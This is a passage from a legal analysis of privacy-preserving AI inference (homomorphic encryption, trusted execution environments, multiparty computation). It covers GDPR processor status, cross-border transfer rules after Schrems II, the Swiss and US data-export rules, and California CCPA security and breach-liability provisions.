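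The existing guidance supported both answers. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, a company that hosts a client's data is a processor even if the data is encrypted. But an office cleaning company generally is not a processor, even though its staff might glimpse a document, because processing personal data is not part of its job.

IMY started from the assumption that a service provider of this kind is a processor, then listed circumstances that could lead to a different answer:

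- The client controls the attestation, the keys and access to the data.
- The TEE is temporary, so no data remains for the provider to return or delete afterwards.
- The provider supplies only computing capacity and does not control what runs in the TEE.
- The provider has no technical means of reaching the content, even for support or after a fault.
- The provider has no practical way to help the client with duties such as answering people's requests about their data.
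- The client can demonstrate that the security works without having to give the provider instructions.

IMY concluded that these circumstances together weighed against treating the mobile operator as a processor. The operator would then be neither a controller nor a processor for the video, much like the cleaning company. But IMY said the outcome would depend on how the service actually worked and on the contract, and that Volvo would have to be able to show that the barriers to the operator worked in practice.

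IMY's reasoning does not directly contradict the EDPB's. Paragraph 15 covers whose viewpoint regulators should use once a company is processing data on a client's behalf, and IMY doubts whether the operator is doing that at all. The report also states that later EDPB guidance could require a new assessment. Still, the two lead to different practical results. The EDPB's concern about outsourcing also applies to Volvo's plan, because Volvo would move work from its own trucks to another company's computers.

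The weakest point in IMY's analysis is the claim that the operator would be technically incapable of reaching the data. IMY acknowledges that some attacks on hardware can defeat a TEE, but its assessment of the operator's role depends on the TEE keeping the operator out. The operator would have physical control of the machines, which would make an attack like that of De Meulemeester and colleagues easier. In their 2025 resolution, Germany's data protection authorities had advised clients to assume that a cloud operator has ways to reach the data. A client that relied on IMY's reasoning would need evidence about the operator's chips and physical security in addition to the attestation.

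IMY's list would not help most clients of commercial AI services. Microsoft runs both the key service and the attestation service for its confidential inferencing, so it would be a processor under either approach. A hospital comes closer to Volvo's design if it rents a confidential VM, runs an open model in it, keeps the keys on its own premises and shuts the VM down after each batch of letters. It would also have to refuse any support arrangement that gave the cloud company access to the content.

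Homomorphic encryption (HE) fits the list poorly, even though the provider learns even less than the host of a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the provider usually chooses and runs the model and its service is to compute on the hospital's letters. IMY did not consider HE, but on its reasoning, a company that computes on ciphertext it cannot read might be a processor even though a company that rents out a TEE might not be.

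### Which duties fall away

If the provider is a processor, it has its own duties under the GDPR, and the EDPB's draft lists the relevant articles. If it is neither a controller nor a processor, it has none of these duties for the hospital's letters. The same would be true if a court judged the ciphertext from the provider's viewpoint and found it anonymous. The table shows both outcomes for a provider that processes the letters.

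| Duty | Provider is a processor (EDPB draft) | Provider is neither controller nor processor (possible under IMY's reasoning) | What the hospital must do either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Article 28 contract required | No Article 28 contract required | Make sure the letters are secure, which in practice still calls for a contract |
| Sub-processors | Needs the hospital's authorisation and must pass on the same duties | No authorisation needed under the GDPR | Assess the risk from everyone who can reach the machines |
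| Security | Article 32 binds the provider directly | Only the hospital is bound | Choose measures that suit the risk and show that they work |
| Breach notice | Must tell the hospital without undue delay | No duty unless the contract contains one | Assess any breach it learns of and notify the authority where required |
| Transfers out of the EU | The transfer rules bind the provider as well | The transfer rules do not bind the provider | Check whether they still bind the hospital, which is unsettled |

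Whether the GDPR covers the provider affects breach reporting even when nobody can read the data. Suppose a thief copies the hospital's ciphertext from the provider's servers in March, and the hospital's private key leaks in June. Together, the two leaks expose the letters. If the provider was a processor, it had to report the theft to the hospital in March, so the hospital would know in June that its patients were at risk. If neither the law nor the contract required a report, the hospital might never find out. Under the EDPB's draft, a company that suffers a security incident may have to reassess whether its supposedly anonymous data has become personal and whether it now has breach duties of its own.

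IMY also emphasised that a client whose provider is not a processor remains responsible for safeguards, such as a duty of confidentiality and a contractual ban on processing the data. A hospital would therefore negotiate many of the same terms as it would with a processor, but the GDPR would not oblige the provider to accept them.

Until a court decides the question, a hospital has good reason to sign an Article 28 contract even with a provider that can prove it cannot read the letters. Signing one that it turns out not to need wastes a little time, but if the hospital skips one that it does need, both it and the provider have broken the law.

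### The proposal to change the definition

EU lawmakers could also settle part of the dispute. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding the relative test to Article 4 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus reform package. Under the wording reproduced by the National Law Review, information would not be personal data for an entity that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another entity can.

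The proposal went further than *EDPS v SRB*, which had tied the answer to the circumstances of each case and left open the position of a company working for a controller. The proposed text referred to an "entity", with no exception for processors. A cloud provider using HE could have cited it to reject the EDPB's approach, though a regulator could still have answered that the separate rules on processors applied.

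The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, partly because of its effect on pseudonymised data. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Member states shared many of these doubts. A compromise draft that leaked in February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. But in written comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Sweden favoured continuing to work on an updated definition.

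Part of the idea survived in the preamble. Under a recital in the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), the controller or the processor should assess whether someone is identifiable in light of its actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities. A provider could argue from this that its own abilities count, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 15 of the EDPB's draft. But a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot override its articles. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a critical commentary, welcomed the reference to actual capabilities but objected to the removal of the test from the article itself. It had earlier warned against letting the body that enforces the law define the law's scope alone.

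On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a position that keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. A working paper from the Council of the EU explains the reasons for a proposed Article 29a, which would move part of the "means reasonably likely" test from the preamble into the body of the law. The article would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation, giving the regulators who wrote paragraph 15 a formal role in explaining how the test works.

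The European Parliament could still bring back the Commission's version. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reports that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. As of 25 October, Parliament as a whole had not adopted a position, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). For now, the existing definition of personal data applies, and a provider that wants to be treated as outside the GDPR must argue its case under *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*.

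## Data sent abroad and access by foreign governments

EU data protection guidance comes closest to requiring private inference when personal data is sent out of the EU. The GDPR's security articles let a hospital weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk, but its rules on these transfers make no allowance for cost. If the government at the destination has excessive powers to read the data, the hospital may have to either make its discharge letters unreadable to the cloud provider or not send them.

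Under Article 44, a transfer must not undermine the protection that the GDPR guarantees. If the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there much as they would within the EU. For other destinations, the sender needs one of the safeguards in Article 46. The usual one is a contract containing standard clauses drafted by the Commission, in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Breaches of the transfer rules are subject to the higher of the GDPR's two maximum fines.

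### Schrems II and US surveillance law

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. His first case led the CJEU to strike down Safe Harbour, an EU–US data transfer arrangement, in 2015. On 16 July 2020, in *Schrems II* (case C-311/18), the court annulled Safe Harbour's successor, the Privacy Shield.

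The judgment focused largely on Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). This law lets US agencies target foreigners outside the country and compels US communications companies, including cloud providers, to help. The court held that surveillance under Section 702 was not limited to what was strictly necessary, so US law did not offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

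The court left the standard clauses in force, but a contract between a hospital and a cloud company does not bind the US government. An exporter that relies on the clauses must therefore check whether law and practice in the destination country undermine them. If they do, the exporter must add a supplementary measure (an extra safeguard that makes up for the gap) or not transfer the data.

### When a contract is not enough

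The European Data Protection Board's Recommendations 01/2020 (EDPB, 2021), adopted in final form on 18 June 2021, describe supplementary measures that could protect personal data sent abroad. The recommendations do not bind courts, but the national authorities that sit on the Board can fine an exporter or suspend its transfers.

The hospital first has to find out whether the problematic law affects its transfer. If Section 702 might apply, the hospital can stop the transfer, add supplementary measures, or look for verifiable evidence of how US agencies use the law in practice. It could ask whether the provider has ever received a Section 702 request and whether US law would forbid the provider to say so. It could also look at court decisions and reports about similar companies. If the evidence shows that Section 702 does not apply to this kind of transfer in practice, the hospital can send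 the letters with only the standard clauses.

If the law does apply, the EDPB considers that contractual and organisational measures alone will generally not be enough. One contractual measure it discusses is a "warrant canary", in which the provider regularly publishes a signed message, for example every 24 hours, stating that it has received no order to disclose data. The hospital treats a missing message as a warning. This works only if local law allows it, the hospital monitors the messages automatically, and the government cannot force the provider to publish a false one. Even then, the agency may already have the letter when the warning comes. A public hospital may not get such a clause, as the EDPB (2023) reported that public bodies had difficulty negotiating tailored contracts for cloud services.

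### Encrypted storage and split processing

The Recommendations contain seven scenarios, or use cases. The EDPB identified effective technical measures for five of them and none for the other two. Use Case 1 covers backup and other purposes for which the provider does not need readable data. Encryption is an effective supplementary measure under these conditions:

1. The exporter encrypts the data strongly before sending it and verifies the recipient's identity.
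2. The encryption can withstand the code-breaking resources of the destination's government.
3. It is strong enough for as long as the data has to stay secret.
4. Well-maintained software without known vulnerabilities carries it out correctly, and someone has verified this, for example through certification.
5. The exporter creates, stores and revokes the keys reliably.
6. Only the exporter holds the keys, or a body it trusts in the European Economic Area (EEA) or a country with equivalent protection.

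The third condition matters for health data because an agency could copy the ciphertext now and keep it until it can decrypt it. A letter about a 30-year-old with HIV may need to stay secret for sixty years. The EDPB is particularly concerned about the public-key algorithms in common use in 2021, which a large quantum computer could break. Paillier's scheme has the same weakness, but CKKS relies on a different mathematical problem that cryptographers generally expect to resist quantum computers.

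In Use Case 5, the EDPB accepts split processing, in which the hospital divides the data so that no part reveals anything on its own, sends each part to an independent processor in a different jurisdiction, and combines the results itself. The EDPB names MPC as one way for the processors to compute together. The hospital must also analyse whether the authorities in each country could identify patients by combining a part with other information they are likely to have.

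Two other conditions would exclude many existing systems. The protocol has to be secure against "active adversaries", meaning operators that break its rules, and few of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed are. There must also be no evidence that the countries' authorities collaborate to obtain all the parts, and neither country's authorities should have the power to reach every processor. An American company and the German subsidiary of another American company might fail this test, since US law could reach both. Putting the servers in different countries also makes MPC slower.

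### Cloud services that need readable data

Ordinary cloud inference falls under the EDPB's Use Case 6, which applies when the hospital sends data to a cloud provider or other processor, the processor needs the data in readable form to do its job, and the authorities at the destination have excessive powers that they use in practice on such transfers. The EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this situation, given the state of the art.

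Encryption in transit and at rest does not prevent access by foreign governments if the provider has the keys. The EDPB notes that US companies subject to Section 702 have to hand over data in their "possession, custody or control", and that this may include the encryption keys. A provider cannot avoid the EDPB's Use Case 6 by stating in its terms that it does not need to look at clients' data, because an ordinary language model can only process a readable prompt, whether or not any employee sees it.

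If no measure works, the hospital must not start the transfer. If the transfer has already started, the hospital must stop it, and the provider must return or destroy the letters it holds.

However, the EDPB did not rule out that future technology might achieve the same business purposes without readable data. Encrypted inference is one such technology, so the question is which methods would now satisfy the regulators.

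### Where HE and TEEs fit

The Recommendations' section on technical measures mentions MPC but not homomorphic encryption or TEEs, so where those two belong has to be inferred from the conditions.

HE fits Use Case 1 best. Its title covers storage "and other purposes" that do not require readable data, and a provider that computes on ciphertext never has the letter in readable form. Use Case 6 does not apply, because the provider does not need the data in the clear. The hospital keeps the private key in Europe, so an agency that compelled the provider to hand over everything would obtain only ciphertext, metadata and the evaluation keys, which are held abroad but do not decrypt anything. The fourth condition could be harder to meet, because the software for running large models under HE is new and few outsiders have checked it.

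A TEE in the United States is a doubtful fit for Use Case 1, whose sixth condition requires the exporter to keep control of the keys. The hospital can withhold its key until attestation succeeds, but the processor still decrypts the letter inside a building that the provider controls. A working key is then in the provider's machine, even if the hospital runs its own key manager.

The measure must also stop a government, not just a curious administrator. Physical attacks like that of De Meulemeester and colleagues need only cheap equipment, and an agency could order the provider to let it into the building. A regulator that applied the conditions strictly would probably not accept a TEE as the only supplementary measure where Section 702 applies in practice. It might accept one as additional protection when the evidence of actual surveillance is weak.

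A TEE is more useful when the machine is in Europe. The EDPB treats remote access by a provider in another country, for example for technical support, as a transfer of data. If an engineer in Virginia can open a letter stored on a server in Frankfurt, the letter can therefore count as transferred out of the EU even though it is still stored in Frankfurt. A TEE that blocks administrators from reading memory would prevent this, and anyone attacking the hardware would have to do it in Frankfurt.

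Homomorphic encryption therefore fits the guidance best, but it is still far too slow for ordinary summaries and is more realistic for narrow tasks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Preventing Financial Fraud Across Different Jurisdictions with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a system for cross-border fraud checks on bank account numbers. The system prevents anyone from logging which account was checked, so a query cannot itself make a customer a suspect. It does only these checks, and any other use would need its own design.

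### The objection from cloud users

Businesses objected that the guidance would prohibit ordinary cloud use. A LexBlog commentary on the 2020 draft argued that the EDPB focused too much on strong encryption as the only effective technical measure for cloud services, and warned that companies would move data to EU servers that might be less secure. Other critics of the draft complained that an exporter could face fines even if no foreign authority ever looked at its data. When the final version appeared, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Final EDPB Recommendations published on supplementary measures for international personal data transfers* (2021) also suggested that organisations might keep more European data in the EEA.

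The EDPB's final text resolves part of this criticism. Use Case 6 is not a general ban on US clouds, because the hospital can show that a problematic law does not affect its transfer in practice. Hildén (2021), in *Mitigating the risk of US surveillance for public sector services*, summarised the rule as a ban on processing readable data in countries whose authorities demand access to data, omitting the exporter's chance to show that those demands do not reach its own data. The EDPB can also reply that the requirement to find an effective measure or stop the transfer came from the CJEU.

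According to the commentary on LexBlog, the EDPB had also overlooked pseudonymisation for cloud services. Use Case 2 in the final text allows transfers of pseudonymised data, but only if foreign authorities could not identify anyone even with the other information they probably have. A hospital would struggle to show this for discharge letters, which describe rare illnesses, dates and circumstances in free text.

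The objection about weaker European servers is harder to answer because Use Case 6 does not compare the risk of foreign surveillance with the risk of ordinary hacking. A hospital that moved its letters from a well-defended US cloud to a badly maintained server in its basement could solve its transfer problem but breach Article 32. It would need a European option that is also secure.

Regulators have enforced the transfer rules in cases where data was processed in readable form. In May 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send European Facebook users' data to the US under standard contractual clauses after *Schrems II*.

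### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

On 10 July 2023, the European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework. It covers US companies that join and commit to its privacy principles. The decision followed an October 2022 executive order that limited US surveillance and led to a Data Protection Review Court, which can examine complaints from Europeans.

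If the hospital's provider is on the Framework's list, Use Case 6 no longer prevents the transfer. A transfer that relies on an adequacy decision does not need supplementary measures, according to SCL's *EDPB informs stakeholders about the implications of the Data Privacy Framework* (2023). Transfers to US companies that are not on the list still need safeguards such as standard clauses. But the US limits on surveillance apply whichever tool the exporter uses, so a hospital that relies on the clauses can also take the Commission's assessment into account. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reported that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

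The CJEU could still invalidate the Framework, as it did its two predecessors. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The court dismissed his claim on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed to the CJEU, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

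The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has given critics of the Framework another argument. The court upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission enforces companies' promises under the Framework, and the adequacy decision refers to the commission's independence. The campaign group founded by Schrems published a response titled *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July 2026, the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the Framework. Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerned commercial enforcement, not government access to data. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge but he had not filed it, according to Duball.

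If the CJEU annulled the Framework, hospitals could still use standard clauses, but they would again have to assess US law themselves. They might have little time, because the court allowed no grace period in 2020. A hospital with a working encrypted or European alternative would be much better prepared than one whose summaries depended on processing readable data in Virginia.

Exporters have another reason to consider such measures while the Framework stands. The EDPB said in the Recommendations that Articles 25 and 32 may require some or all of them for the particular data, even under an adequacy decision. The same applies to data that stays within the EEA. Adequate transfers still need no supplementary measures to make up for foreign law, so the hospital no longer needs encryption for that purpose. It may still need encryption to protect the data from hackers, careless staff and accidental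 logging, and it can take cost into account again when assessing that need.

### European data centres and the CLOUD Act

Some providers offer to process prompts only in the EU, which can avoid a transfer but does not necessarily put the data beyond the reach of US law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require US providers to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Unlike Section 702, it concerns criminal investigations. Adrian Lobsiger (2025), Switzerland's federal data protection commissioner, described it in his slides *Public Cloud und Datenschutz* as applying to US proceedings over serious offences, with legal remedies in the United States.

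According to a decision by German data protection authorities, summarised by DataGuidance, a client that uses a European subsidiary of a foreign group must examine each processor strictly and case by case, and make sure that the processor can keep its contractual promises. This check is part of choosing a processor under Article 28, so the hospital has to make it even if the letter never leaves Frankfurt.

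Encryption matters as much for a CLOUD Act order as for Section 702. A provider ordered to hand over a hospital's prompts can produce readable text if it has kept logs, but only ciphertext if the hospital holds the keys. Zero data retention also helps against an order for past prompts, since the provider may have nothing left to hand over.

### The Swiss resolution on public bodies

Swiss regulators have drawn a stricter conclusion than the EDPB. Switzerland is outside the EU, but its data protection law is broadly in line with the GDPR. In November 2025, privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection commissioners, published its *Resolution zur Auslagerung von Datenbearbeitungen in die Cloud* on public bodies' use of online software services. Under the resolution, public bodies may use international services for sensitive personal data or data under a legal duty of secrecy only if they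 encrypt the data themselves and the provider has no access to the key.

The commissioners gave five reasons:

- Most online services do not offer end-to-end encryption that would stop the provider from reading the data.
- Swiss authorities cannot adequately check how global companies manage software changes, staff and long chains of subcontractors.
- A public body that uses these services loses control and can limit the harm only by keeping sensitive data in its own domain.
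- It is often unclear whether the law on official secrets allows outsourcing at all.
- The CLOUD Act can oblige US providers to hand over data from Swiss data centres without following the rules on international legal assistance.

This standard would apply directly to a cantonal hospital that wanted to use a US company's model to summarise its letters. HE would meet it, but it is less clear whether a TEE would, because the resolution does not discuss keys that only the provider's protected hardware can use. Attestation and a public log of software would address part of the second reason, since a client could see when the software changed, but they would not address the concern about staff and subcontractors.

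The resolution has limited legal force. The canton of Glarus opted out of it. A spokesperson for the Federal Chancellery said it did not bind the federal administration, according to heise online's *Switzerland*, although *Swiss Government Agencies Transition to Open Source Cloud Solutions*, a 2026 article on the EU's Interoperable Europe portal, calls it a mandate for federal, cantonal and municipal agencies. In the heise online report, the lawyer Martin Steiger doubts that many cloud services can be used meaningfully with continuous encryption. He also notes that earlier statements by cantonal regulators against Microsoft 365 had hardly any consequences.

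The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch criticised the reasoning, arguing that the resolution amounts to a ban on online software for the data in question and ignores the Swiss counterpart of the Data Privacy Framework. It added that US intelligence services are more likely to want payment or telecoms data than health data. It also argued that a fair assessment would compare a large cloud company's security, including the risk of access by US authorities, with the weaknesses of the realistic alternatives. This is a fair criticism of a rule that applies whatever the alternative. It is less persuasive about health data, because intelligence services' preference for other data does not address criminal investigations or the duty of medical secrecy.

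### The US rule on bulk data

The United States also restricts data going abroad. A Justice Department rule, which followed an executive order of February 2024 and took effect in April 2025, limits access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It applies to China, Russia, Iran and three other "countries of concern", and to people or companies linked to them. The rule covers health records when a transaction involves more than 10,000 people. It prohibits some deals and restricts others, including many contracts with suppliers. A US hospital group that hired a Chinese-owned cloud company to summarise 50,000 patients' letters could fall under the restrictions.

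A restricted deal can go ahead only if the US party meets requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) does name homomorphic encryption, as an example of a privacy-enhancing technology, but does not oblige anyone to use it. A company chooses a combination of four kinds of measure:

- It can reduce or mask the data, for example by aggregating or pseudonymising it.
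- It can encrypt the data in transit and in storage. It must then keep the keys apart from the data and outside countries of concern, and must not give the restricted party access to them.
- It can use privacy-preserving computation, such as HE, or differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide individual records.
- It can set access controls that keep the restricted party out.

CISA requires that the combination of measures "fully and effectively prevent access" by the restricted party to data that is identifiable, linkable, unencrypted or decryptable with commonly available technology. A company that relies on computation techniques must also ensure that the result does not let the restricted party reconstruct the data, and it may not let that party join a computation that depends on trusted participants. This appears to rule out MPC in which a Chinese operator holds one share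 and secrecy depends on the two operators not colluding. CISA does not mention TEEs, but a TEE run by the restricted party would be hard to justify when cheap equipment can break it.

Whichever measures it chooses, the company must also require multi-factor authentication or, where that is not feasible, long passwords. It must fix known exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 45 days, update its inventory of IT equipment at least monthly and keep security logs for at least 12 months. It must assess the risks to the data and should review that assessment every year. These duties cover systems that handle the data even if it is encrypted, so the US rule avoids the European dispute over whether ciphertext is still personal data.

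For the providers it covers, the CISA standard is stricter than Article 32 of the GDPR, because a company cannot justify access to readable data by citing the cost of preventing it. The hospital group could not use ordinary inference on the Chinese-owned cloud, because the provider would have the letters in memory as plaintext. Homomorphic encryption could meet the data requirement if the group kept the keys in the United States, but it is so slow today that choosing another provider would be far cheaper.

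## What California law requires, and how it rewards encryption

The federal rule on bulk data covers only dealings with a few countries and the companies linked to them. When the California retailer sends its support chats to an American cloud company, the main privacy law that applies is the CCPA. The CCPA does not restrict sending data abroad, and its general security duty does not mention encryption. But if intruders steal certain kinds of data, customers can sue for a fixed sum only if the data was unencrypted. The retailer therefore has a financial reason to encrypt, and it can estimate the amount at stake.

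### The duty of reasonable security

Section 1798.100 of California's Civil Code, in the text reproduced by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, requires a business to protect the personal information it collects with reasonable security suited to the nature of the information. An older provision, section 1798.81.5, imposes a similar duty for a shorter list of sensitive data. According to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a company that passes such data to a contractor must also make the contractor promise reasonable security.

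Neither section defines "reasonable". In a 2016 report on data breaches, the state's attorney general argued that a company lacked reasonable security if it had not adopted every applicable control on a list from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes and enforces rules under the CCPA, has since included a more detailed list in its rules for cybersecurity audits. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* treats the CPPA's list as a roadmap to reasonable security, so it could matter even to companies that do not have to carry out an audit.

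The list in the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) includes encryption of personal information "at rest and in transit", but has no item for data in use. A retailer whose provider encrypts its connections and stored logs satisfies that item even though the model computes on plaintext. The retailer still has to protect the plaintext in other ways, because the list also covers access controls, network monitoring and oversight of service providers.

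### The contract with a service provider

The retailer's contract with the cloud company must name the specific purposes for which the company will process the data, such as "sorting support chats by type of complaint." A general reference to the whole agreement is not enough. The contract must forbid the company from selling the data, sharing it for advertising or, with some exceptions, combining it with data from other sources. It must also require the company to give the data the same level of protection that the CCPA requires of the retailer, and to tell the retailer if it can no longer do so. Any subcontractor needs a contract with the same terms.

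The retailer must also have the right to check how the company uses the data. The CPPA gives automated scans and yearly audits as examples. The CCPA generally protects a business from liability for its service provider's violations if the business had no reason to expect them, but a retailer that never tests the company's systems or enforces the contract might lose this protection.

Attestation could help here, because checking it before each batch of chats would give the retailer regular technical tests and a record of them. The tests would not cover copies of chats or results that the provider stores elsewhere.

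### Using client data to improve the service

California law gives the provider more freedom to use client data than the GDPR does. Under section 7050 of the regulations, a service provider may use the data internally to build or improve the services it supplies to the client, even if the contract does not list this purpose. The use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and the provider may not use the data to perform services for someone else.

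The CPPA illustrates the limit with an email marketing company. The company may study how one client's customers respond to messages, use the findings to improve its service and offer the improved service to everyone. But it may not use that client's mailing list to send messages for another client.

By analogy, a cloud company could argue that it may train its model on the retailer's chats because training improves the service the retailer buys. The argument is much weaker if the model can reveal the retailer's customer details to another client, since that resembles reusing the mailing list. The retailer can avoid the dispute by banning training in the contract, as the large providers' terms already do by default. With HE, the provider never has readable chats to train on, so the retailer does not have to rely on the contractual ban.

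Section 7050 also allows a provider to use client data to detect security incidents and protect against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity. This gives abuse-monitoring logs a clearer legal basis than they have under the GDPR, where keeping them may make the provider a controller.

### The right to sue after a breach

Section 1798.150 lets consumers sue a business after some data breaches without proving a financial loss. The stolen information must be "nonencrypted and nonredacted", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.150* (2026). The breach must also result from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security. The customers have to prove that the retailer's security was unreasonable, whereas the Bulgarian tax agency bore the burden of proof in the CJEU's case.

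The section covers much less information than the CCPA's general definition of personal information. It applies to a person's name combined with an item such as a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, medical information, or a payment card number with the code needed to use it. It also applies to an email address combined with a password or security answer that opens the account. In *Gardiner v. Walmart* (2021), a federal court in California dismissed a claim partly because the customer had not alleged that thieves obtained his card's security code.

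Damages originally ranged from $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, and have ranged from $107 to $799 since January 2025 (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*). Consumers with larger actual losses can claim those instead. The law summarised in LegiScan's *CA AB3286* adjusts the amounts for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, so the next adjustment is due in January 2027.

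Suppose intruders steal the chats of 50,000 California customers, and every chat contains data on the list:

- At the minimum, the retailer owes 50,000 × $107 = $5.35 million.
- At the maximum, it owes 50,000 × $799 = $39.95 million.

Courts choose a figure within the range based on factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. Most support chats contain only names, addresses and order numbers, which are not on the list. If only 2,000 customers had sent a photo of their driver's licence to prove their identity, the range would fall to between $214,000 and about $1.6 million.

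Customers must give the business 30 days' notice before claiming these fixed amounts, and the business can avoid paying them if it actually cures the violation. Improving security after the breach does not count as a cure. Because the section refers to the business's own failure, customers would normally sue the retailer, not the cloud company. They might also be able to sue a provider that meets the CCPA's definition of a business.

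According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the section lets customers sue only over these breaches, not over other CCPA violations such as a missing contract term. For other violations, the CPPA or the attorney general can seek up to $2,663 each, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves children's data. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) describes the increase to these amounts.

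### Whether data in memory counts as encrypted

The CCPA does not define "nonencrypted", but California's separate breach notification law defines "encrypted", and a court could borrow that definition. According to LegiScan's *CA AB964*, a 2015 bill, encrypted data is data "rendered unusable, unreadable, or indecipherable to an unauthorized person" through a generally accepted security technology. This definition suggests that a court should look at the data in the form the intruder took it.

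In ordinary inference, an intruder who copies the server's memory gets readable text, so the data would probably count as nonencrypted even if the provider had encrypted every disk and connection. One copy of the memory would contain only the chats in progress and any the provider had cached, so an intruder would need lasting access, or the provider's logs, to collect data on 50,000 customers.

With a TEE, anyone who copies the confidential VM's memory gets ciphertext, which fits the definition. The GPU's memory is harder to classify because it holds plaintext behind hardware barriers, but an intruder who cannot get past them takes no data. If an attacker breaks through them, or a fault in the inference program sends chats to an outside log, the stolen data is readable and the retailer cannot rely on the exclusion.

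HE fits the definition best because an intruder could take only ciphertext. A customer might question, though, whether a new system for running models under HE is "generally accepted". With MPC, a lawyer could dispute whether splitting data counts as encryption, and an intruder who took the shares from both servers could combine them into readable data.

The section may also apply when nobody has broken into a system. In *M.G. v. Therapymatch* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed against a company that connects patients with therapists, based on allegations that its website had disclosed users' information to Google without their consent. Neither *Therapymatch* nor *Gardiner* concerned data taken from a server's memory, but *Therapymatch* suggests that a retailer could face claims if its provider's software sends readable chats to the wrong company.

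### What the exclusion is worth to the retailer

The retailer can compare the possible damages with the cost of private inference. Based on the test of BERT-Base by You and colleagues, classifying 100,000 short chats under HE would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, or about $3,300 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Without encryption, it would cost less than a dollar. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a theft from the provider's memory that exposed listed data on 50,000 customers, the expected damages at the minimum rate would be $5,350. This is comparable to the cost of HE, but it depends on the assumed probability.

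A TEE would add about seven minutes of GPU time to the same job, even at the largest slowdown in the published tests. If the provider offers a TEE, the retailer has little reason to refuse it because of cost.

However, the exclusion also covers redacted data, and redaction is cheaper than either method. If the retailer's software removes licence numbers, card numbers and passwords before sending the chats, the retailer avoids the fixed damages for those details. Private inference is worth more when the model needs the sensitive details, such as when an insurer uses the model to summarise medical claims.

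### Notifying customers

The breach notification law applies whether or not customers sue. It requires a company to notify California residents if someone acquires their unencrypted personal information without authorisation (reproduced in Justia's *2022 California Code*, 2022). The California Legislature's *AB 2828* (2016) extended this requirement to cases where an intruder takes encrypted information together with a key that could make it readable.

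In private inference, the rule about keys means that a theft of ciphertext and evaluation keys from an HE provider would not trigger the duty to notify. An intruder who also took the retailer's private key could read the chats, and the retailer would have to notify its customers if the stolen data was of a type the law lists.

Since January 2026, a company has had 30 calendar days after discovering or learning of a breach to notify the people affected, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026). A cloud company that holds data for a client must tell the client immediately after discovering a breach, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

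### Cybersecurity audits

The CPPA's regulations on audits, risk assessments and automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026. A business must complete a cybersecurity audit every year if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Other businesses above the CCPA's revenue threshold must do so if, in the previous year, they processed the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers.

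The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) lists the first audit deadlines by revenue. Businesses with revenue over $100 million must certify an audit by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by 1 April 2029, and smaller ones by 1 April 2030. The retailer has sales of a few hundred million dollars, so if it meets one of the other tests, its first audit will cover the year that begins on 1 January 2027.

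The auditor must consider whether the security programme suits the size and complexity of the business, given the state of the art and the cost. Article 32 of the GDPR lists similar factors. The regulations also allow the auditor to examine measures that are not on the list, so the auditor could ask how the provider protects data in use, but is not required to.

Audit findings must not rely mainly on assertions by the company's management. A record of signed attestations from a TEE would be better evidence than a manager's statement that the protection was on. The cloud company must give the retailer's auditor all the relevant information it has, which could include these records.

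### Risk assessments

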